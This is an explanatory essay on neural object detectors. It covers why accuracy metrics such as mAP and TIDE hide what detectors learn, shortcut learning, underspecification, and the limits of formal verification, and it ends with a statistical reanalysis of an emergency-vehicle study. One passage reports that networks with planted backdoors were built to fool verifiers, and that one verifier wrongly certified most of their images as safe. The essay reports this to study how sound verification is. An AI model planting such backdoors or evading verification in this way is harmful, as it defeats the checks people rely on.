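# Explaining neural object detectors, and why accuracy does not show what they have learned

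## What an object detector does and what its accuracy score measures

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box carries a class label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers use detectors in automated driving, surveillance cameras and medical imaging. To build one, people draw boxes around the objects in many thousands of images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its calculations) until its boxes come close to the hand-drawn ones. The developers then score the detector on images they kept out of training.

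The accuracy score measures how well the predicted boxes match the labeled ones, not which parts of the image the detector used to produce them. A detector that finds cars by their outline can get the same score as one that finds them by the road underneath. The difference appears only in images of cars off the road, such as a car on a lawn.

### From pixels to boxes

Suppose a street camera takes an image 1,280 pixels wide and 640 high, with four cars in it. Each pixel is three numbers (red, green, blue), so the detector receives about 2.5 million numbers. The first part of the network, the backbone, passes them through many layers. In the most common design, each layer computes weighted sums over small patches of the previous layer's output. The backbone outputs a feature map, a coarser grid in which each cell holds a few hundred numbers describing its part of the image. If each cell covers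 32 by 32 pixels, the map has 40 by 20 cells. Because every layer combines patches of the previous one, a cell in a late layer depends on a region much wider than its own 32 pixels, often wider than the car, so the road, the kerb and the neighbouring cars also affect its numbers.

The second part of the network turns these features into candidate boxes. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a paper on explanation methods, recent detectors usually predict three things for each candidate: the corners of the box, an "objectness" score for whether the box holds any object, and a probability for each class. Several versions of the YOLO detector multiply the objectness score by the class probability to get the confidence. Boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

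One car covers several cells, so the detector tends to draw several boxes around it. Most detectors remove the extras with a fixed procedure called non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next most confident box remaining. When two parked cars overlap heavily in the image, this procedure can delete a correct box on the second one. Finally, the software drops any box below a chosen confidence and outputs the rest.

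Detectors fall into three main families. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Its ancestor R-CNN was slow because it ran the network separately on each of about 2,000 regions per image, according to the course notes *Lecture 14*. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and classes for the whole grid in a single pass. DETR, which uses the transformer architecture, starts from a fixed number of learned "queries", each of which yields one box or the answer "no object". Its training discourages duplicates, so it needs no suppression step.

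### Scoring the boxes

To score a detector, a tester has to decide when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labelled box is 90 pixels wide and 60 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 30 pixels too far to the right, they share 60 × 60 = 3,600 square pixels and together cover 7,200, so the IoU is 0.5. A predicted box can therefore be off by a third of its width and still reach the customary threshold of 0.5.

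*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rest of the standard procedure. A box is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a labelled object exceeds the threshold, and each object can match at most one box. Every other box is a false alarm, and every object without a matching box is missed. The tester then sorts all boxes from highest to lowest confidence and works down the list, computing precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all labelled objects matched so far.

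Say the detector returns five boxes for the four cars in the street image, which we can call A, B, C and D.

| Confidence | Box lies on | IoU | Result at threshold 0.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car A | 0.88 | correct | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | car B | 0.72 | correct | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.75 | a rubbish skip | 0 | false alarm | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | car C | 0.58 | correct | 3/4 | 3/4 |
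| 0.40 | car D | 0.35 | false alarm | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve after smoothing, in which each precision is replaced with the highest precision at that recall or any higher recall. In this example, the smoothed precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0, because the detector never correctly boxes car D. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.6875.

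Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. On COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, testers also average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Our five boxes score 0.69 at the lowest threshold, 0.25 at 0.75, where only the box on car A still counts as correct, and 0 at 0.90. The average over all ten thresholds is 0.36. A COCO score therefore depends a good deal on how tightly the boxes fit the objects.

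AP uses only the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it. It also does not depend on which cars the detector finds.

### What an error breakdown adds

TIDE, a toolbox built by Bolya and colleagues, shows which kinds of error lower a detector's AP. It sorts errors into six types: wrong class, poor placement, both at once, a duplicate, a box on background, and a missed object. For each type, it computes how much fixing only those errors would raise AP. In the street image, correcting the poor placement by moving the last box squarely onto car D would raise AP from 0.69 to 0.90, while deleting the background box on the skip would raise it only to 0.75.

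Older tools corrected one type of error after another and kept each correction in place. Bolya and colleagues object that the gain credited to each type then depends on the order of the corrections. In the toy set, for example, deleting the box on the skip raises the score by 0.06 if it comes first and by 0.10 if it comes after the correction to car D.

These error types describe the detector's output but don't identify the cause of the error. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of missed objects, traced most errors in TIDE's placement category to the part of the detector that assigns classes, which is not where an engineer would look first.

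AP and TIDE also add up each detector's errors without recording which object each error belongs to. Another detector could produce five boxes with the same confidences and overlaps, except that it places its box well on car D and badly on car C. Its AP would still be 0.6875 and its TIDE breakdown would be identical, even though the two detectors would fail in different conditions if car C were in sunlight and car D in shade.

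### Comparing detectors object by object

In *Differences in Detection*, Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) keep that record by running mAP's matching procedure on two detectors and sorting the labelled objects into four sets: found by both, found only by the first, found only by the second, and found by neither. For the two imaginary detectors above, the sets are {A, B}, {C}, {D} and the empty set. When a detector misses an object, they also look up the TIDE error responsible, so a tester can tabulate one detector's errors against the other's.

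Their main comparison uses the 5,000 validation images of COCO, which contain about 37,000 labelled objects. Both detectors are versions of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage design, one with a convolutional backbone (ConvNeXt-v2) and one with a transformer backbone (ViTDet). The convolutional version has a slightly higher mAP, a much higher average recall, and by far the larger set of objects that it alone finds. But the transformer version finds some objects that the convolutional one misses, so the convolutional version is not simply the same detector with fewer misses, as its mAP and recall might suggest.

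In a second experiment, Theodoridis and colleagues compare one detector's results on clean COCO images with its results on the same images with random noise added. As expected, the detector misses many objects in the noisy images that it found in the clean ones. But it also finds a few that it had missed in the clean images. They call this unintuitive and do not explain it. A drop in mAP combines losses and gains into one net figure, so it does not show gains of this kind.

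*Differences in Detection* is a short paper accepted by a CVPR 2026 workshop, according to its announcement (Theodoridis, 2026). Its sets cover only labelled objects, so they leave out false alarms. Including false alarms would mean matching two detectors' boxes directly, and there is no settled rule for that. The labels are also less reliable than they seem, since two later re-annotations of the same COCO images contain 41,000 and 47,000 objects. The main experiment is good evidence that two accuracy scores do not measure how much two detectors overlap in the objects they find. But it compares only one trained copy of each network, and another copy might have missed different objects, so it is weak evidence about convolutional and transformer backbones in general.

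Detectors with nearly equal scores can be right on different items. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) reports results on images from a driving simulator, where YOLOv8n and RT-DETR reached mAPs of 0.522 and 0.530. At least one of them was right on about 90% of items and both were right on about 73%, so exactly one was right on roughly 18%. These items include false alarms as well as real objects, and simulated streets are simpler than real ones, so the 18% does not apply to a real camera. The comparison with another pair in the study is more informative, since exactly one detector was right on only about 9% of items for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which belong to the same family.

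### One score, two rules

Two detectors can also agree on every object in the test set but have learned different things. In the smallest example, each detector has two inputs, "vehicle shape" and "road", each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and reports a vehicle if the sum exceeds 0.5. The first detector has weights (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1).

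| Image | Shape | Road | Sum, weights (1, 0) | Sum, weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on a road | 1 | 1 | 1, vehicle | 1, vehicle |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0, nothing | 0, nothing |
| Vehicle in a field | 1 | 0 | 1, vehicle | 0, nothing |
| Empty road | 0 | 1 | 0, nothing | 1, vehicle |

If the test set contains only images of the first two kinds, both detectors are 100% accurate. Adding more images of those kinds will not distinguish the detectors, but adding one image of a vehicle in a field will.

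Training cannot separate them either. It usually changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. When shape and road always occur together, their inputs are equal, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays the same. Suppose training stops once the weights add up to 1. A detector that started at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and finds the vehicle in the field, while one that started at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7) and misses it. Developers normally draw the starting weights at random, so the rule this detector learns depends on chance.

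Something similar happens in full-sized networks. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) cites an empirical study by D'Amour and colleagues in which models that differed only in their random seed performed about equally well on familiar data but varied widely on unfamiliar data. We can read the rule from the toy model's two weights, but not from the millions of weights in a full-sized network.

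With real detectors, a tester has to change something and watch the output. Thakur and Singhal (2026) did this in *LexiDet-OVD* with detectors that take the name of the wanted object as text. On 800 COCO images, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World-v2 had almost the same AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 (75.2 and 75.8 out of 100) when averaged over equivalent wordings, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles". But the gap between the best and worst wording averaged 23.4 points for Grounding DINO and 6.6 for YOLO-World-v2.

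### Context and shortcuts

The "road" input in the toy detector is an example of context, everything in the image outside the object, including other objects and the background. In the second detector, "road" is also a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in every setting where people use the detector.

The second term comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who apply it to decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape would also have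 worked on the original images, as would the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that testing on images like the originals cannot distinguish these three rules.

Shortcuts and context overlap, but they are not the same. A shortcut can lie inside the object. Geirhos and colleagues show an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label an elephant. Much context is also not a shortcut. A car half hidden behind a hedge may show too few pixels to be identified on its own, and the road and traffic around it provide the remaining evidence. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, lists this among the benefits of context, along with narrowing the search to places where an object is likely to be. People also use context, and react faster to objects in their expected surroundings.

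According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), whether using context is a fault depends on the task. Relying on the water behind a duck is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their features, but the water is relevant evidence if the task is to classify them by habitat. For detectors, the place of use matters as much as the task. A detector that relies on the road to find vehicles loses little accuracy with a camera fixed above a motorway, where almost every vehicle has road under it. The same detector on a drone searching for cars that have left the road will miss those cars.

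## Why a detector's weights do not tell us how it will behave

We can tell from the toy detector's two weights which vehicles it will miss. YOLOv8n, a working detector, is the smallest of the five YOLOv8 detectors that Ultralytics released in January 2023. Its standard version, for the 80 classes of COCO, has 3,157,200 parameters. Anyone can download and read them, but nobody can tell from them whether the detector will find a pedestrian in fog.

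### What anyone can write down

YOLOv8n normally takes an image of 640 by 640 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which is 1,228,800 numbers. Its first layer has 16 filters. Each filter multiplies the 27 values in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels by 27 weights, adds up the products, then rescales and shifts the sum. The layer then applies a function called SiLU, which turns the result z into z/(1 + e^−z). SiLU turns 4 into 3.93 and −4 into −0.07, so large positive values pass almost unchanged and large negative ones become nearly zero. The layer has 16 × 27 = 432 weights and 32 numbers for rescaling and shifting, or 464 parameters. Counting every layer this way gives the model's total of 3,157,200 parameters.

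The later layers mostly repeat these operations, and a few copy, join or enlarge feature maps. The last layer outputs 8,400 candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and 80 class scores. A box's confidence is its highest class score, because YOLOv8 has no separate objectness score.

The same image and weights give the same boxes, apart from small numerical differences between machines. These differences arise because computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two graphics cards may add the same products in different orders and produce confidences that differ in a late decimal place. This usually changes the list of boxes only if a confidence or an overlap is almost exactly at a cutoff.

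### From weights to function

Ultralytics puts one pass through YOLOv8n at 8.7 billion operations, or about 4.35 billion multiplications, each with an addition. A person doing one multiplication and one addition every second would need 138 years to process a single image. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, grants that one could predict a network's result by tracing every neuron's response from the weights and the image. She argues that in all but the smallest networks it would be hard to predict the result any other way, and that even a complete trace would leave unclear how much each neuron contributed.

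The main obstacle to predicting a detector's behaviour from its weights is that we do not know what procedure they carry out, rather than the length of the calculation. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, compare neural networks with the program that Appel and Haken used in 1977 to prove the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The program checked 1,834 graphs and ran for more than a month, and no human can go through its steps by hand. But Appel and Haken knew which graph it was checking at any moment and how, because it followed the procedure they would have followed themselves. Duede and Davey then imagine a network that has learned from examples to tell whether a graph is four-colourable, and has never made a mistake. We could still say which graph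 it was working on, but not how it was judging the graph.

A detector's behavior is hard to predict from its weights partly because of the thresholds between its layers. If every layer computed only weighted sums, an engineer could combine all the layers into one, and each pixel would have a single fixed weight for each output. The thresholds make the effect of one pixel depend on the values of the others.

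Even a very small network's behavior can be hard to predict from its weights. One such network has a single input between 0 and 1, and every layer computes 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Each layer therefore doubles numbers up to ½ and turns a larger x into 2 − 2x. Ten such layers contain only 20 ReLUs and repeat the same few weights, but their output rises and falls 512 times as the input goes from 0 to 1. As a result, an input of 0.300 gives an output of 0.800, while 0.301 gives 0.224. A mathematician can still work out the pattern because all the layers are alike, but in a trained detector they are all different.

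The other part of the difficulty is that the intermediate numbers have no names. In the position paper *Towards Transparent Machine Learning*, Juliano (2019) imagines a learning procedure that produces source code instead of weights. His mock-up of an early result is a list of functions whose names are strings of letters and digits and whose inputs are _0, _1, _2 and so on. He calls this "the labeling problem", and it concerns more than names, because readable code also has to consist of parts that programmers know. One number in YOLOv8n's feature maps might increase when wheels are present, another when dark edges appear above light ones, and a third when something appears for which there is no word. Researchers have had some success naming such features, but no one has a complete list for a detector.

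The only general way to learn what a detector of ordinary size will output for an arbitrary image is to run it. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that a theory of a large network would be a list of facts such as "the weight from this unit to that unit is 0.95423", and that the only way to apply the theory to an input would be to run the network on that input. He concludes that no one can prove that a network has any general property across a set of inputs. That conclusion is too strong, because engineers have proved such properties for small networks and small sets of images.

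### From function to world

Running the detector shows its output for one image, but an engineer wants to know how it behaves in a situation, such as when there is a person in fog. A table of YOLOv8n's output for every possible image would have 256^1,228,800 rows, a number with almost three million digits. To look up "a person in fog", someone would first have to find the rows that show one, and nobody has a rule for identifying them from their pixels.

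Physics can partly predict how fog changes an image. In even fog, an object of brightness J at distance d appears with brightness J·t + A·(1 − t), where A is the fog's brightness and t = e^(−βd) is the share of light that gets through. When visibility is about 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, so t = 0.22 for a person 50 metres away. If the fog has a brightness of 200 (out of 255), a dark coat with a brightness of 60 appears at 169 at that distance. By varying β, an engineer can turn one clear photograph with known distances into many foggy ones, but they all show the same scene in perfectly even fog. Real fog drifts in banks, lights up in front of headlamps and leaves droplets on the lens, and each new street needs its own starting photograph.

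Training another network to sort images into foggy and clear would not solve the problem, because nobody could read the function it learned either. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that there is no universally robust criterion for when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data. An engineer with ten thousand foggy training images therefore cannot be sure in advance that they cover the kind of fog that appears tomorrow.

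### From training to weights

One might hope to predict the behaviour from the training procedure instead. Duede and Davey point out that this procedure is transparent, and students in a first course often write their own version. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, gives the quantity that training aims to make small as

R_P(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)],

where X is an image, Y its correct label, f the network and L the size of the error, and E takes the average over images and labels from the source P. A test on new images from P estimates the same average. Rare conditions count for little in it.

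Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in fog. Detector A misses 5 of the 20 and detector B misses 15, but B misses 10 fewer in clear weather. Both have the same overall recall, but A finds 75% of the pedestrians in fog and B finds 25%. Even if B did no better than A in clear weather, its overall recall would be only 0.1 percentage points lower. When recall is near 90%, a test on 10,000 pedestrians has a random error of about 0.3 points, so it could not reliably detect that difference.

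In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues, whose study of random seeds is described earlier, gave this problem its usual name, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. The study included 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, whose performance varied far more on some degraded images, such as pixelated photographs, than on ordinary ones. It found a similar spread among networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

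These were classifiers, and equally good evidence for detectors is harder to find. Grounding DINO and YOLO-World-v2 had nearly the same AP but reacted very differently to rewording in Thakur and Singhal's experiment. However, they differ in design as well as in their starting weights, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of chance. Still, detectors learn by the same kind of procedure as classifiers, and I know of no feature of box prediction that would remove the problem.

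Developers can reproduce a particular copy by fixing the random seed, but they still do not know which rule it has learned. Underspecification no longer affects that copy once its weights are final, because its behaviour in fog is then settled, even if nobody knows it yet. It matters again at the next update, because a copy of YOLOv8n retrained with a few thousand additional images may have the same mAP as the old one but do much worse in fog. The old test results in fog therefore do not apply to the new copy.

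### Transparent, intelligible, predictable

Duede, a philosopher of science, writes that neural networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because every weight can be inspected, but that they lack an intelligible interpretation that connects the parts of the calculation with the things in the world it is about. He borrows three terms from the philosopher Zerilli. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible if people can in principle decipher how its parts relate, and fathomable if a person can immediately grasp how it gets from features to outputs. A small linear regression is all three. A large random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees, is intelligible tree by tree but unfathomable as a whole. YOLOv8n is tractable but mostly neither intelligible nor fathomable.

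Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what one knows about a program. Algorithmic transparency, which she also calls functional, is knowledge of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run, including the hardware and the input data. Only run transparency exposes some faults, and Creel's example is a cosmic ray flipping a bit in the computer of a balloon-borne telescope. For a detector, the fault might be that the camera's software shrinks images by a different method from the one used in training.

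Creel argues that any of the three kinds of transparency can exist without the others. For example, an engineer can log every number in a run of YOLOv8n and still not know what algorithm the detector follows. Creel allows that for smaller networks we do know, in a sense, how the code carries out the algorithm. Duede and Davey argue that trained networks lack structural transparency too, because nobody can say how weights carry out an unknown algorithm. They all agree that we don't know the algorithm itself.

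All of these terms concern understanding a system, which is different from being able to predict it. Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes the two in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). In that study, predictability means that a system does what people expect, and understandability means that it does so for intelligible reasons.

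Understanding a network and predicting its output are different things, and either is possible without the other. We understand the ten-layer network above completely, but anyone who knows its input only to two decimal places cannot predict its output. An operator who doesn't understand a detector over a motorway may still be able to predict how well it will work. If it has found about 98% of cars every month for two years, the operator can reasonably expect about 98% next month. Understanding becomes valuable when the conditions change. An engineer who knew that the detector relied on the road could predict that it would miss cars in a field before anyone had a picture of a car in a field.

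### What a proof can cover

Formal verification is the main attempt to predict a network's behaviour without running it on each image. The engineer specifies a set of images and a property, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every image in the set. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes this process for α,β-CROWN, a leading tool. The user supplies the network, an interval for each input number, a set that should contain the outputs, and a time limit, and the tool returns "true", "false" or "unknown".

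A verifier calculates the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer, from the inputs to the outputs. If a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.9 and 1.9. The resulting limits on the output are certain but often too wide, because the calculation does not account for two units depending on the same pixel. α,β-CROWN reduces this problem by passing linear formulas through the layers instead of plain intervals. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), if the limits are still inconclusive, the tool splits the set of inputs into smaller parts and repeats the calculation on each, processing tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics card.

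The number of parts can grow very fast. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks with ReLU thresholds is NP-complete. In practice, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The problem is this hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, while 1 − a turns "true" into "false" and vice versa. A network built from these pieces can check a long list of conditions of the form "at least one of these three statements holds". (Further ReLUs can check that each input is exactly 0 or 1.) Deciding whether any input satisfies the whole list is 3-SAT, a well-known problem for which nobody has found a fast general method.

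The theorem is about the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Katz and colleagues also verified properties of aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, although 300 ReLUs can be on or off in about 2 × 10^90 combinations. YOLOv8n uses SiLU, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but SiLU closely resembles ReLU for large inputs and is not obviously easier to verify.

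For a detector, the intervals also have to pass through the IoU calculation. *VerifIoU* (2024) does this for a network that draws one box around a runway, and compares two ways of doing it. Take a labelled box 90 pixels wide and 60 high, whose left edge is at 0. Suppose the verifier has shown that, for all permitted changes to the image, the predicted box has the correct top and bottom, a left edge between 5 and 15 and a right edge between 95 and 105. One method bounds each arithmetic step separately:

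- The shared area is between 75 × 60 = 4,500 and 85 × 60 = 5,100.
- The area of the predicted box is between 80 × 60 = 4,800 and 100 × 60 = 6,000.
- The area that both boxes cover together is the labelled area (5,400) plus the predicted area minus the shared area, so between 5,100 and 6,900.
- The IoU is therefore between 4,500/6,900 = 0.65 and 5,100/5,100 = 1.

The other method bounds the IoU formula as a whole. Here the IoU equals (90 − left edge)/(right edge), so it lies between 75/105 = 0.71 and 85/95 = 0.89. If the engineer requires an IoU of at least 0.7, only this method proves that the predicted box meets the requirement. The first method combines the small shared area from a left edge at 15 with the large predicted box from a left edge at 5, although no box can have both edges.

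*VerifIoU* leaves non-maximum suppression and standard detectors such as YOLO to future work. The annual competition for verifiers includes a much reduced YOLO. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes it as a YOLOv2 with a far smaller backbone, which takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and predicts five boxes in each of 13 × 13 cells. YOLOv8n takes about 150 times as many input values. Verifiers try to prove that, under every permitted change to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. This property applies to the network's raw output, so it does not cover false alarms or the removal of duplicates. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still describes a YOLOv2 with a reduced backbone. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust,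 concludes that formal verification does not yet apply to large detectors and datasets.

*LipSSD* also discusses an alternative, median smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes the median of the resulting boxes. This method gives guarantees on box coordinates and classes as long as the total change to the image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to its pixel values, stays within a set limit. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a limit of 1 at YOLOv8n's image size allows every value to change at once by less than a quarter of one brightness level out of 255.

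Fog changes an image by much more than that. In the earlier example, it raised the coat by 109 levels, from 60 to 169. An engineer could set the verifier to let every pixel vary by up to 109 levels, but the resulting set would include images in which the coat and the street behind it are exactly the same grey. No detector could find the person in those images, so the property would be false for every detector. The foggy images are a tiny part of the set, and separate intervals for each pixel cannot isolate them. The engineer could instead put the fog formula in front of the network and let only β vary. A successful proof would then hold only for one photograph and that formula.

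Other researchers have studied large changes in one place rather than small changes everywhere. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies a network that marks key points on an aeroplane when objects may cover parts of the image. The verifier succeeds on a smaller share of images when the required accuracy is higher, and on a consistently smaller share when the objects overlap the aeroplane than when they cover only the background. The researchers attribute the effect of stricter accuracy to the verifier's limits being too wide, so a failed proof does not mean that the network fails.

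A proof about a network's weights can also fail to hold for the program that runs them, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and ignore rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested several verifiers on networks with planted backdoors, and one method within α,β-CROWN wrongly reported 97% of the images as safe. These networks were built to fool verifiers, so the 97% figure is not an error rate for ordinary detectors.

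### Determinism and aircraft

A detector is deterministic, so its behaviour is predictable in principle, given the exact image. Nguyen similarly argues that networks consist entirely of mathematics and code, so theory and object cannot differ as they can in physics. But tomorrow's image does not exist yet, and the engineer knows only that it may show a person in fog. Weather forecasters are in a comparable position. *Limits to prediction* explains that small differences in the starting conditions tend to grow, so limited measurements limit the forecast, however well the forecaster knows the physics. The engineer can collect images of fog and run the detector on them, but that is testing the detector rather than predicting its behaviour from its weights.

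Regulators approve aircraft partly on the basis of tests, but those tests support broader conclusions than tests of detectors do, because engineers have a theory that extends the results. Regulators require an airliner's structure to carry one and a half times the largest load they expect in service. If a wing holds at that load, engineers can infer that it will hold at smaller ones, because they know how stress depends on load. Nobody has a comparable rule for detectors, so a detector that passes a test in thick fog may still fail in thin fog. In the experiment by Theodoridis and colleagues, adding noise to images even led a detector to find a few objects that it had missed in the clean ones.

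Worden bases his case against neural networks on this. He argues that testing a device mainly gives engineers confidence in a theory of how it works, and they then rely on that theory for cases they have not tested. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that it works for those 120 cases.

That is too pessimistic, because testing can limit how often we should expect the table to be wrong. If someone draws 3,000 pairs of numbers at random from those that users will enter, and the table gives the right answer for all of them, then its error rate on such pairs is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds however complicated the table is, though we would still not know which pairs it gets wrong. Nguyen notes that medicine often produces reliable results with only a partial understanding of the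 mechanisms. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán defends a general version of this idea, which he calls computational reliabilism. It holds that evidence of reliability from outside an algorithm can justify trusting it.

So testing can justify trust in a detector that nobody understands, provided the test images are a fair sample of the images it will be used on. The same calculation applies to 3,000 pedestrians in fog, but only for fog, streets and cameras like those in the sample. It gives no bound for a new viewing angle, the kind of change that made an experimental US Air Force missile recogniser fail. It also does not help with a condition that the testers never thought to record, such as whether there was a building behind the vehicle.

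## Emergency vehicles: comparing accuracy with and without buildings in view

In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) tested a detector of emergency vehicles. They compared how often it found the vehicles in an ordinary set of photographs and in sets where every photograph showed a building, a person or both.

The researchers assume that nobody can guarantee which features a detector learns, even with good training data, and that the usual scores would not reveal a reliance on buildings. Heatmaps mark the parts of an image that contributed to an output, but viewers have to interpret them. The researchers instead wanted a number that describes the detector across many images and that a tester can compute without seeing the weights.

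### The method and the result

The researchers collected 394 photographs through Google Images and labelled six classes of vehicle: medical, fire, police, mobile communications, rescue, and tow truck. They then fine-tuned YOLOv8, a detector already trained on other images, by continuing its training on these photographs. The labelling software set aside 43 images as an ordinary test set, and the researchers checked that it had the same class proportions as the training data.

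Buildings and people were common in the training images, so the researchers expected both to affect the detector. They compiled three more test sets of 43 images each, again with the same class proportions. Otherwise, a set with more fire engines might score higher simply because fire engines are easy to find. Every image in these sets shows at least one person, at least one building, or at least one of each.

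Finally, they ran the detector on all four sets, counted the correct detections by hand and divided by the number of vehicles. They call the result accuracy, but it is closer to recall, because a false alarm on an empty stretch of road does not change it. The differences and intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Test set | Vehicles found | Share found | Difference from ordinary set (points) | Rough 95% interval |
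|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34 of 54 | 63.0% | | |
| People | 25 of 45 | 55.6% | −7 | −27 to +12 |
| Buildings | 40 of 48 | 83.3% | +20 | +4 to +37 |
| People and buildings | 38 of 58 | 65.5% | +3 | −15 to +20 |

Vonder Haar and colleagues conclude that buildings contributed greatly to correct detections. They add that on images with buildings, the detector was often more confident, placed its boxes better and produced fewer duplicates, but they give no figures. They do not call the reliance on buildings a fault, since a developer may want to keep it.

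Their interpretation of the other two sets is less settled. They say that people did not help detection and may have hurt it. In their results table they list people and buildings together as contributing to detection, but in their conclusion they say that the combination had no effect. The method has no rule for how large a difference must be to count as an effect.

### How much could be chance

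The gain on the buildings set is 40/48 − 34/54 = 0.833 − 0.630 = 0.204. If every vehicle is an independent trial, the standard error of this difference (the typical size of its random error) is

√(0.833 × 0.167/48 + 0.630 × 0.370/54) = √(0.00289 + 0.00432) = 0.085.

A rough 95% interval, extending 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from 4 to 37 points. Buildings would hardly matter at the low end of that range, but at the high end they would account for almost every vehicle the detector missed in the ordinary set.

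The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the detector finds vehicles equally often in both kinds of image. The detector found 74 of the 102 vehicles in the two sets combined, a rate of 0.725. If that rate applied to both sets, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.725 × 0.275 × (1/48 + 1/54)) = 0.0885. The observed gap is 2.30 times this standard error, which gives p = 0.021.

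But the researchers compared three sets with the ordinary one, and each comparison could have produced a low p-value by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.064, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had more than one chance of finding an effect even if we count only the effects they expected before the test, because they expected effects of both buildings and people.

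Vehicles in one photograph are also not independent, because they share its lighting and blur. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on tests of language models, gives a correction for items that come in groups:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of vehicles, s is 1 for a found vehicle and 0 for a missed one, s̄ is the average of s, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different vehicles in the same image. Suppose no image has more than two vehicles and the detector always finds both vehicles in a pair or neither. The ordinary set then has 11 images with two vehicles, which raises its squared standard error by 22/54, or 41%. The buildings set has five such images, which raises its squared standard error by 10/48, or 21%. The interval for the gain widens and now runs from 1 to 40 points.

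The interval could be even wider. If one ordinary image showed a row of 12 vehicles, one image with buildings showed a row of six, and the detector found all or none of each row, the interval would run from −7 to 48 points. Vonder Haar and colleagues report only the total number of vehicles in each set, so a reader cannot tell which interval is right.

They admit that some detections were hard to score, either because the class was right but the box had the wrong dimensions, or because the detector gave one vehicle two classes. They argue that the comparison remains meaningful because they scored all four sets in the same way. Consistent scoring protects against a rule that is too strict or too lenient everywhere, but a few borderline decisions could still happen to favour one set. If a second person rejected two of the 40 correct detections in the buildings set, the gain would fall to 16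 points and the simple interval would run from −1 to 33.

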